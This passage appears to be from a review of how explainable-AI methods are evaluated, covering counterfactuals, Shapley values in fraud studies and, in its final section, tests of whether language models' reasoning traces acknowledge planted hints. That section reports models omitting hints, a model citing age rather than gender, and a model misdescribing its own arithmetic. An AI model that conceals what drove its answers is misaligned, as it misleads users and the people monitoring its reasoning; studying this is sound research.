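A computed metric gives the same value every time, so its reliability is 1. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the reliability of the ratings is 0.60, the observed correlation will be about 0.50 × √0.60 = 0.39. This reduces the power to detect the correlation with 30 explanations from about 80% to 56%.

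The figure of 0.60 is only an illustration. Liedeker and colleagues describe agreement between individual raters as low and the reliability of the averaged ratings as higher but still modest, but they don't give the values. Part of the problem may be that the explanations were too similar. The merged score had a standard deviation of only 0.22 between explanations, on a scale three points wide. The explanations all came from a single method that already aims for small, realistic changes, which leaves little difference for the metrics or the raters to detect.

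Even so, the study is good evidence that no single metric can replace human ratings everywhere. With a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.80 would appear as about 0.62, and the study would have detected it more than 90% of the time in each dataset. No metric correlated significantly with ratings in all three datasets. Moderate correlations in particular datasets are still quite possible.

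### People who disagree about what is difficult

Raters may want different things from an explanation, so low agreement between them isn't always noise. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. One participant considered the loan amount the easiest thing to change, while another considered it the hardest.

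Ordinary proximity does not account for such differences. Suppose one option raises income by 20% of its range and the other lowers the loan by 30% of its range. Proximity is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so raising income scores better. For someone who finds income twice as hard to change as the loan, the weighted distances are 0.4 and 0.3, and lowering the loan is better.

In a pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 participants chose the option with better proximity 63.81% of the time and the one with better sparsity 69.51%. The researchers conclude that these metrics fail to capture what people prefer. But they had selected only pairs on which proximity disagreed with a version weighted by the researchers' own guesses about difficulty. The 63.81% therefore shows that participants agreed with plain proximity more often than with the weighted version. It doesn't estimate how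 often proximity would match people's choices on ordinary pairs.

In the main study, Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from each of 41 people to estimate that person's weights. Participants then chose from new pairs on which plain and personally weighted proximity disagreed, and took the option favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time. Plain proximity matched only about 20% of these choices, down from 64% in the pilot, largely because it was now being compared with a better measure. The loans were imaginary, but the personal weights predicted new choices, so at least some of the disagreement between people reflected consistent preferences.

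Participants also had limits on the changes they would accept. Someone might accept raising their income to $8,000 but reject $8,500 outright, whatever the alternative. Making a suggested change smaller may therefore matter little if the person would still reject it. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) found with 362 participants that acceptance of suggested changes did not correlate with their size, although willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes.

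### Ratings that predict other ratings

Human judgements of counterfactuals show some consistency. Domnich, Välja and colleagues collected ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people for *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They deliberately included bad ones, such as advice to change one's age. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a six-point scale, a much wider range than in the newer study by Liedeker and colleagues. Understandability was the best-rated quality, and it would also be the best-rated in the newer study if lower scores were better there.

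In a follow-up, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Domnich, Veski and colleagues predicted each person's satisfaction from their ratings of seven other qualities. R-squared was about 0.72 even for counterfactuals not used to train the model. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether the changes were realistic to make) and trust (whether the person believed the changes would bring about the desired outcome).

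The predictors behind this high figure were human ratings rather than computed metrics, so it does not contradict the negative figures in the newer study. The wording probably also raised it somewhat, because people rated satisfaction by whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", which is close to the definition of trust. Without feasibility and trust, R-squared fell to 0.58.

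The result suggests that the seven computed metrics leave something out. None of them measures whether a person could actually make the change, which Liedeker and colleagues name as a possible missing factor. However, they did not ask participants about it, and it would make little sense for mushrooms, which cannot change their odour.

### When closer counterfactuals helped but got the same ratings

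All of these studies asked people for their opinions or preferences. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) also measured performance. Participants chose combinations of five plants to feed a pack of imaginary aliens and tried to make the pack grow. After every second round, they saw counterfactuals showing which choices would have worked better. One group saw the smallest changes that would have helped, so its explanations were better on proximity. The other group saw only combinations from the training data, which were meant to be more realistic.

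Among the 74 people Kuhl and colleagues analysed, the group shown counterfactuals with the smallest changes had significantly larger packs in the last two of 12 rounds, although the researchers had expected the realistic counterfactuals to help more. The evidence is not strong, since the groups did not differ significantly over the whole game. Realism may also matter more in a familiar setting, because people have no prior knowledge of what a typical alien diet looks like.

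The two groups rated the helpfulness of the feedback almost identically, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64. The more successful group was also no better at naming the plants that mattered. From the ratings alone, Kuhl and colleagues would have had no reason to prefer either kind of counterfactual. The weak correlations that Liedeker and colleagues found between proximity and ratings therefore don't rule out that closer counterfactuals help people learn.

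## Eight versions of Shapley values used by fraud analysts

The studies of counterfactuals mostly asked people for their opinions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recorded both opinions and decisions and compared them with automatic scores. They tested eight versions of the Shapley value, a popular kind of feature attribution for tabular data. The version with the best insertion score was among the least clear to people, and no version reliably improved their decisions.

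### A Shapley value with two features

A feature's Shapley value is the change in a model's score when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.9 if the account is new and the delivery address is foreign, 0.5 if only the account is new, 0.3 if only the address is foreign, and 0.1 if neither is true. The payment to be explained comes from a new account and has a foreign delivery address.

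Adding the new account first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding it after the address raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The new account's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.5. Adding the address raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

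For $d$ features, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The value of feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

### What replaces an absent feature

The example treated an absent feature as a "no", but there are other choices, just as there are in deletion tests. Suppose that half of all past payments had both features and the other half had neither. The same model and payment then give different Shapley values:

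| Version | What replaces absent features | New account | Foreign address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Marginal | Values from one random past payment | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate random payment for each feature | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Conditional | Values from past payments that match the features present | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The conditional version splits the credit evenly because each feature's value can be inferred from the other's in this data. It would do so even if the model did not use the address. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has a similar example, in which a feature with zero weight gets as much credit as one the model uses.

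Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the dispute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues preferred it for risk management, because the marginal version runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, the marginal version scores a payment with a new account and a domestic address, though no past payment had both. But the conditional version needs enough similar past cases, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found it highly sensitive to sparse data.

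Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested these four versions and four others. The mean baseline uses each feature's average, and the uniform version draws random values from a fixed range. The counterfactual version takes values from altered inputs that reach a chosen output. The filtered conditional version draws on past cases whose model scores fall within a chosen range. In the example, this last version would give the same values as the zero baseline if the range covered only low scores.

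### One procedure and one interface

An exact Shapley value requires a score for every subset of features. The card-payment dataset in the study has 54 features and therefore about 18 million billion subsets. Software packages approximate the value in different ways, so two packages can disagree even when they calculate the same version.

To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a common procedure to train neural networks to predict each version's values. They checked the predictions against a slower, more thorough estimate and described the match as close. For the zero baseline and the filtered conditional version, the network picked the same top feature as the slower estimate 90% of the time. It did so only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, so people may have been reacting partly to prediction errors in those two versions.

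The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases, or about 100 each. The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and card payments, so fraud was only one of the tasks. Every version used the same screen layout, with the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants saw the versions in random order, along with cases that had no explanation.

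For each case, participants answered "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing. The clarity rating measures their opinion of the explanation, which is close to plausibility, while the confidence rating measures how sure they are of their own decision. Only accuracy, the share of correct decisions, measures how useful the explanation is.

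### Automatic scores beside people's answers

The table gives average ranks, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), on two of the automatic metrics, sparsity and contrastivity. Sparsity measures how concentrated an attribution is on a few features (for counterfactuals, it meant the number of changed features). Contrastivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes enough to flip the decision, relative to the change in the model's score.

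The human results are odds ratios. If people call 60% of explanations clear, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.52 raises those odds to 2.28, which corresponds to a share of about 70%, and a ratio of 0.68 lowers the share to about 50%. The ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each version with no explanation. Clarity has no such no-explanation control, so its ratios compare each version with the average of all eight.

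| Version | Sparsity rank | Contrastivity rank | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.40 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
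| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The filtered conditional version scored best on sparsity, contrastivity and insertion, but people called it clear less often than average. The zero baseline scored best on deletion and worst on clarity. The joint-marginal version was the clearest, although it tied for last on insertion.

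Across the eight versions, the Spearman correlation with clarity is about −0.67 for insertion and −0.41 for deletion. A positive value would mean that better scores went with clearer explanations. With only eight items, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 in magnitude to be statistically significant. These results therefore don't establish that better scores go with less clear explanations, but they make a strong positive relationship unlikely.

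Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared metrics with ratings case by case, adjusting for difficulty and experience. None of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and higher sparsity scores were associated with lower confidence. They take this as evidence against the common belief that people prefer explanations with fewer features. However, their sparsity measure is a ratio that falls as an attribution gets sparser. If they did not reverse it, the negative result would mean that sparser explanations were associated with higher confidence.

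The interface was also a poor test of that belief. Every version showed people four bars, so a sparse attribution didn't give them less to read and probably just made some of the bars very short.

The clarity ratings seem to reflect real difficulty. People had rated both the zero-baseline and uniform versions as confusing. The zero baseline made the typical review 16% slower than no explanation, and the uniform version made it 11% slower. Part of the problem may be that zero is an odd reference point for features such as age.

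The clearest version's lead is less certain. The marginal and joint-marginal versions gave similar attributions and had the same deletion and insertion scores. Their clarity ratios, 1.18 and 1.52, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

### More confidence without better decisions

No version had a reliable effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that none had an effect. For the joint-marginal version, the published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 1.74 for the odds ratio. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with this version could be anywhere from 76% to 87%, and a change to either figure would matter to a fraud department.

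The confidence results are firmer. The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions had odds ratios of 1.58, 1.55 and 1.49, and the filtered conditional version also had a significant effect. If analysts had been strongly confident in half of all decisions, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The uniform version's ratio was only 1.02, and three others were too close to 1 to rule out no effect, so the paper's claim in its abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong.

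An analyst who feels sure is less likely to recheck the payment history or ask a colleague. If an explanation raises analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy, they check less even though there are just as many errors to catch. A developer who treats higher confidence as a sign of a good explanation may therefore be misled.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their results are a warning sign of that bias but don't demonstrate it, because the average confidence they report doesn't show whether the increase was on right or wrong decisions. If people had been too unsure before, some increase would be an improvement. A direct test would check whether explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

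*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied software that predicts how business processes will turn out, and found that no style of explanation significantly changed confidence. Counterfactual explanations improved performance but did less well on satisfaction and simplicity.

### Advice for and against the conditional version

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise designers to prefer the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity. They contradict this advice in the same sentence by warning against the conditional version because it raises confidence without improving accuracy.

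The results support the warning. The conditional version's clarity ratio of 1.23 is not significantly better than average, while its effect on confidence is among the largest in the study. The joint-marginal version is a safer choice on this evidence, since it was significantly clearer than average and had no significant effect on confidence. But its clarity doesn't make it faithful, and it replaces every absent feature independently, which can produce very unrealistic inputs.

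The advice also may not apply to images or text, because all five datasets were tables. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their results aren't very favorable to explanations, so there is no obvious sign of commercial bias, but outsiders can't rerun the part of the study that used the company's private payment data.

### Two earlier studies with the same three analysts

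Two earlier fraud studies used only professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three fraud analysts real payments that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter splits a decision tree's output into contributions from each feature.

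In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic version of Jesus and colleagues' experiment with the same analysts. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected payments so that half were fraudulent. They also let analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, and added fake explanations that listed random or irrelevant features.

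They judged decisions mainly by the revenue lost through errors, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i + \sum_{\text{approved fraud}} \alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the payment's value in dollars, $\beta$ the chance of losing the sale, $\delta$ the chance of losing the customer, and $\lambda$ the customer's expected future business as a multiple of the payment. The weight $\alpha$ covers the costs of letting fraud through. Unlike accuracy, this measure weights a wrong decision on a $10 order differently from one on a $1,000 order.

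| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud (2021) | Accuracy, 15% fraud (2024) | Revenue lost (2024) | Seconds per case (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
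| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that real explanations helped, and random features did about as well as any real method. LIME had the highest accuracy but also the largest loss of revenue, so even two measures of the same human decisions can rank explanation methods in opposite orders.

They call their conclusion drastically different from that of the earlier study, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two studies roughly agree on whether explanations improve correctness.

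Analysts were most accurate with transaction data alone in 2021 but least accurate with it in 2024. The share of fraud could explain part of this reversal. In 2021, analysts with data alone caught 36% of the fraud and blocked 16% of legitimate payments. With explanations, they caught less fraud but also blocked fewer legitimate payments, which matters more for accuracy when most payments are legitimate. If those rates had stayed the same with 15% fraud, accuracy would have been 77% with data alone and 78% to 80% with explanations, reversing the 2021 ranking.

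This supports Amarasinghe and colleagues' argument that small design choices can decide a study's conclusion. However, both studies always introduced the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided that problem by randomising the order, and they had many more participants. But their experiment was less realistic than the 2024 study, because most participants were not fraud analysts, nobody could pass a case to a colleague, and every error counted equally. The three studies share two authors, Jesus and Bizarro, so their shared finding that explanations did not reliably improve decisions is not independent confirmation.

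## Three classifiers scoring the same reasoning traces

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this trace looks like a record of how they reached the answer. A common way to test its faithfulness is to plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. This requires a rule for what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found that three automatic classifiers gave different results for the same traces.

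### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If hints change a model's answer on 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on the answers.

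Turpin and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B (described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, and their explanations never mentioned it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

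*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to newer models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### The same traces with three faithfulness rates

Young took his traces from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026). He gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public), first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint added as text made the model switch to the hinted answer.

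The first classifier looks for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor said, and it marked 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second uses the same patterns but sends traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which decide by majority vote. It marked 82.6% as faithful. The third is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every trace and marked 69.7% as faithful.

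The gap between the second and third classifiers depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave the answer before (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Tags around the question contain the answer (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
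| The answer comes from a stolen key (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The grading program expects the answer (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the gap is 43.4 points, and their faithfulness rate is the highest of the five hint types on one classifier but the second lowest on Sonnet. In *Lie to Me*, Young used Sonnet's labels and concluded that models are least open about social pressure. With the other classifier, he would have found that they almost always acknowledge the professor.

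The patterns-and-panel classifier marked 56 of the 2,034 sycophancy traces as unfaithful. Sonnet marked 54 of those and another 883. Kappa between the two classifiers is only 0.06, but with totals this different it could not have exceeded about 0.064, so the low value does not show that they have almost nothing in common. Sonnet applied a stricter standard, and nearly all the disagreements were traces that only Sonnet marked as unfaithful.

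Two classifiers can also have similar overall rates and still disagree about many individual traces. On the grader hints, the two rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the classifiers disagreed about 543 traces, or 19%. Sonnet was stricter on 313 of these and more lenient on 230, so most of the differences cancelled out.

### First place or seventh

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful:

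| Model | Patterns only | Patterns and panel (rank) | Claude Sonnet 4 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |

Qwen3.5-27B falls from first to seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90). Young describes the rankings as reversible in one paper and stable in the other. Eight of the 12 models move by at most one place, so the reversals come mainly from the other four.

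The overall rates are also hard to compare because each depends on which kinds of hint changed the model's answers. Suppose two models both acknowledge 78% of grader hints and 54% of sycophancy hints, as classified by Sonnet. If 90% of the first model's changed answers come from grader hints, its overall rate is about 76%. If 90% of the second's come from sycophancy hints, its rate is about 56%. The second model looks far less faithful, although it acknowledges each kind of hint just as often. Comparing models within one kind of hint would avoid this problem.

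Young opens his paper by asking whether DeepSeek-R1 is 39% faithful or 95%. Of the model's three published rates, 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%, only the last two come from the same traces. The 39% comes from Chen and colleagues, who also used a Sonnet-based classifier, but with a different prompt, less explicit hints and possibly an older version of the model. The choice of classifier therefore accounts for the 20 points between 74.8% and 94.8%, but nobody can tell how much of the remaining 36 points it explains.

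### Mentioning a hint and treating it as a reason

Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. In one of his examples, the trace notes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and "also" arrives at B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor and mark the trace as faithful. Sonnet marks it as unfaithful because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

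Young considers both readings defensible, but his method of selecting cases favours the stricter one. Without the hint, the model had chosen a different answer, so its knowledge of chemistry alone had not led it to B. If the hint caused the switch, a trace that credits the chemistry gives the wrong reason. Someone monitoring the model would still at least learn from the mention that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

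Young built the classifiers to different standards, so some disagreement was inevitable. He asked the panel and Sonnet the same question, whether the answer depended on the hint, but the panel never received traces that matched a text pattern. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of a trace (roughly 1,000 tokens), and for most models the typical trace was longer.

The published rates for patterns alone are inconsistent, so it is unclear how much the panel contributed. The rates by model average about 74%, as Young states, but the rates by hint average about 82%. The panel therefore added either about eight percentage points or less than one.

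Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, notes that the same model can answer the same question differently across runs. Young used settings that reduce this variation, but he recorded only one answer without a hint for each question. The answer switched in 54% of runs with the stolen key, but in only 11% with the supposed earlier answer. Chance switches, which involve no influence to acknowledge, could therefore make up a larger share of the consistency cases. This might partly explain why those hints have such a low rate on Sonnet's labels.

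The result also depends on whether the classifier is applied to the reasoning trace or the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this gap suppression, but he had told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss the hint.

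### No human labels to settle it

Young has no human labels to show which classifier is right. He says labelling 10,276 traces by hand was not feasible, but even a few hundred labels would have helped, especially for the 883 sycophancy traces that only Sonnet classified as "unfaithful".

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their language-model judge against their own labels. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that about 16 in every 100 traces acknowledged the hint, and that the judge flagged about 14, only five of them correctly. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed with the human labels about 84% of the time.

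Giving two judges the same detailed instructions seems to make their rankings agree more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 current open-weight models. Its standard was closer to dependence than to mention, since the trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. The two judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.85, compared with 0.67 in Young's study. One judge still gave every model a higher rate than the other did, so the absolute numbers depended on the judge.

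### Whether an unmentioned hint shows unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava raise the more basic objection that a trace may be incomplete because it doesn't mention the hint, but still be accurate about the rest of the model's reasoning. A chain of thought compresses a vast amount of computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out.

The hint test classified at least 80% of the traces from three small models as unfaithful in every setting. Two other tests were then applied to those traces. One replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the traces passed in many settings, and up to 60% passed for one model. The other test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counted the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. For one model, at least half of the traces eligible for this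 test passed.

These tests show that the content of the trace affected the answer, but not that the trace reveals why the model chose it. The forgetting test is also easy to pass, because one influential step is enough. Zaman and Srivastava make the narrower claim that missing hint words don't by themselves prove unfaithfulness, and their results support that.

Their next argument is weaker. They generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. They interpret the rise as a sign that models leave the hint out for lack of space. But the chance of at least one mention can only rise as $k$ grows. If each trace mentioned the hint with a probability of 13%, the chance for 16 traces would be:

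$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A model that omits the hint 87% of the time could therefore produce the same figure, and a user normally reads one trace, not 16. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone would have produced similar growth for other hints, yet mentions of those hints barely rose for the small models. That doesn't follow either, because the curve stays flat whenever the probability of a mention is near zero. They also sampled more traces rather than longer ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of space.

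Zaman and Srivastava's causal analysis is more informative. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Leaving the hint out but inserting the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. For the professor hint, they found a significant indirect effect in every combination of small model and dataset, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

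So these traces helped produce the model's answer rather than being added after it had settled on one. This finding is of limited help to a reader, though, because a trace can pass the professor's influence on to the answer without revealing that there was a professor.

Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. Their definition of faithfulness also includes completeness, meaning that an explanation discloses every critical cause of the answer. By this definition, a trace that omits the hint that changed the answer is unfaithful. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "faithfulness" means. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, omitting a decisive hint is a serious fault, but it doesn't make everything else in the trace false.

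The case against chains of thought also includes evidence that doesn't involve hints. Barez and colleagues cite a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with remembered sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Researchers may eventually be able to avoid judging the text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers predicted whether it would use a hint. They did this about as well as a language model that read the whole trace.

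### Tests without a planted hint

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) test self-consistency instead. Their method, CC-SHAP, computes one attribution for the model's answer and another for its explanation, then compares them. If the model's answer about the film review in the first section depended mostly on "superb" and its explanation mostly on "drags", the explanation would get a low score. A high score is less conclusive, because a model could write a false explanation from the same words that determined its answer.

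Other self-consistency checks test whether the model's answers match its own explanation. If, according to the explanation, a certain change to the input would reverse the answer, the researcher makes that change and runs the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied such checks to several types of explanation and found that the results depended on the model and the dataset.

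Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the concepts that explanations cite with the concepts that change the answer. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

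To measure a concept's effect, they compare the distribution of answers before and after the change, $P$ and $P'$:

$$\text{effect} = \sum_{y} P'(y) \ln \frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers. The effect of the swap is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42, and it would be zero if gender made no difference. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason, taken across all the concepts in a question.

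Unlike the hint test, this method can find influences that nobody planted. Matton and colleagues found that three models' explanations left out the effect of safety measures on a social-bias task and made misleading claims about medical evidence. But the study used another language model to judge whether an explanation treated a concept as influential, and Young's classifiers disagreed on the same kind of judgement.

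### Recent results for and against self-explanations

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other language models then predict its judgement of a patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

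$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Chains of thought gave similar results to explanations written for users. Explanations from other models that gave the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain information that other models can't easily infer.

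Accuracy improved by 4 to 11 points, less than these percentages may suggest. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the pedestrians' genders.

These results don't contradict the hint test. The patient records contain no hints, so a model isn't penalized if its explanations never mention following a professor. Also, the predictors were language models, and people might gain more or less from the same explanations.

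Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on planted biases or reasoning errors will stop being informative as models improve. But Gema and colleagues found that current models still omit influences. They gave 15 models information about a user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. All 15 were less likely to state a decision to follow those leanings when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

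Some of these omissions may have occurred because the user's preference didn't influence the answer. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases. Each topic had two sides, so a model that ignored the preference but took a side would match it about half the time by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model hadn't committed to a side when it lacked the information, but a match still doesn't prove influence.

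Results also differ on whether larger models give more faithful explanations. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered traces to see whether the answer changed, and found that larger, more capable models were less faithful on most tasks. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Young found no strong relationship between size and faithfulness.

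One possible cause of Lanham and colleagues' result is that a more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so changing the trace affects its answer less. This makes the trace less necessary to the answer, which is a different fault from giving a false reason.

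## Testing the metrics on explanations known to be right or wrong

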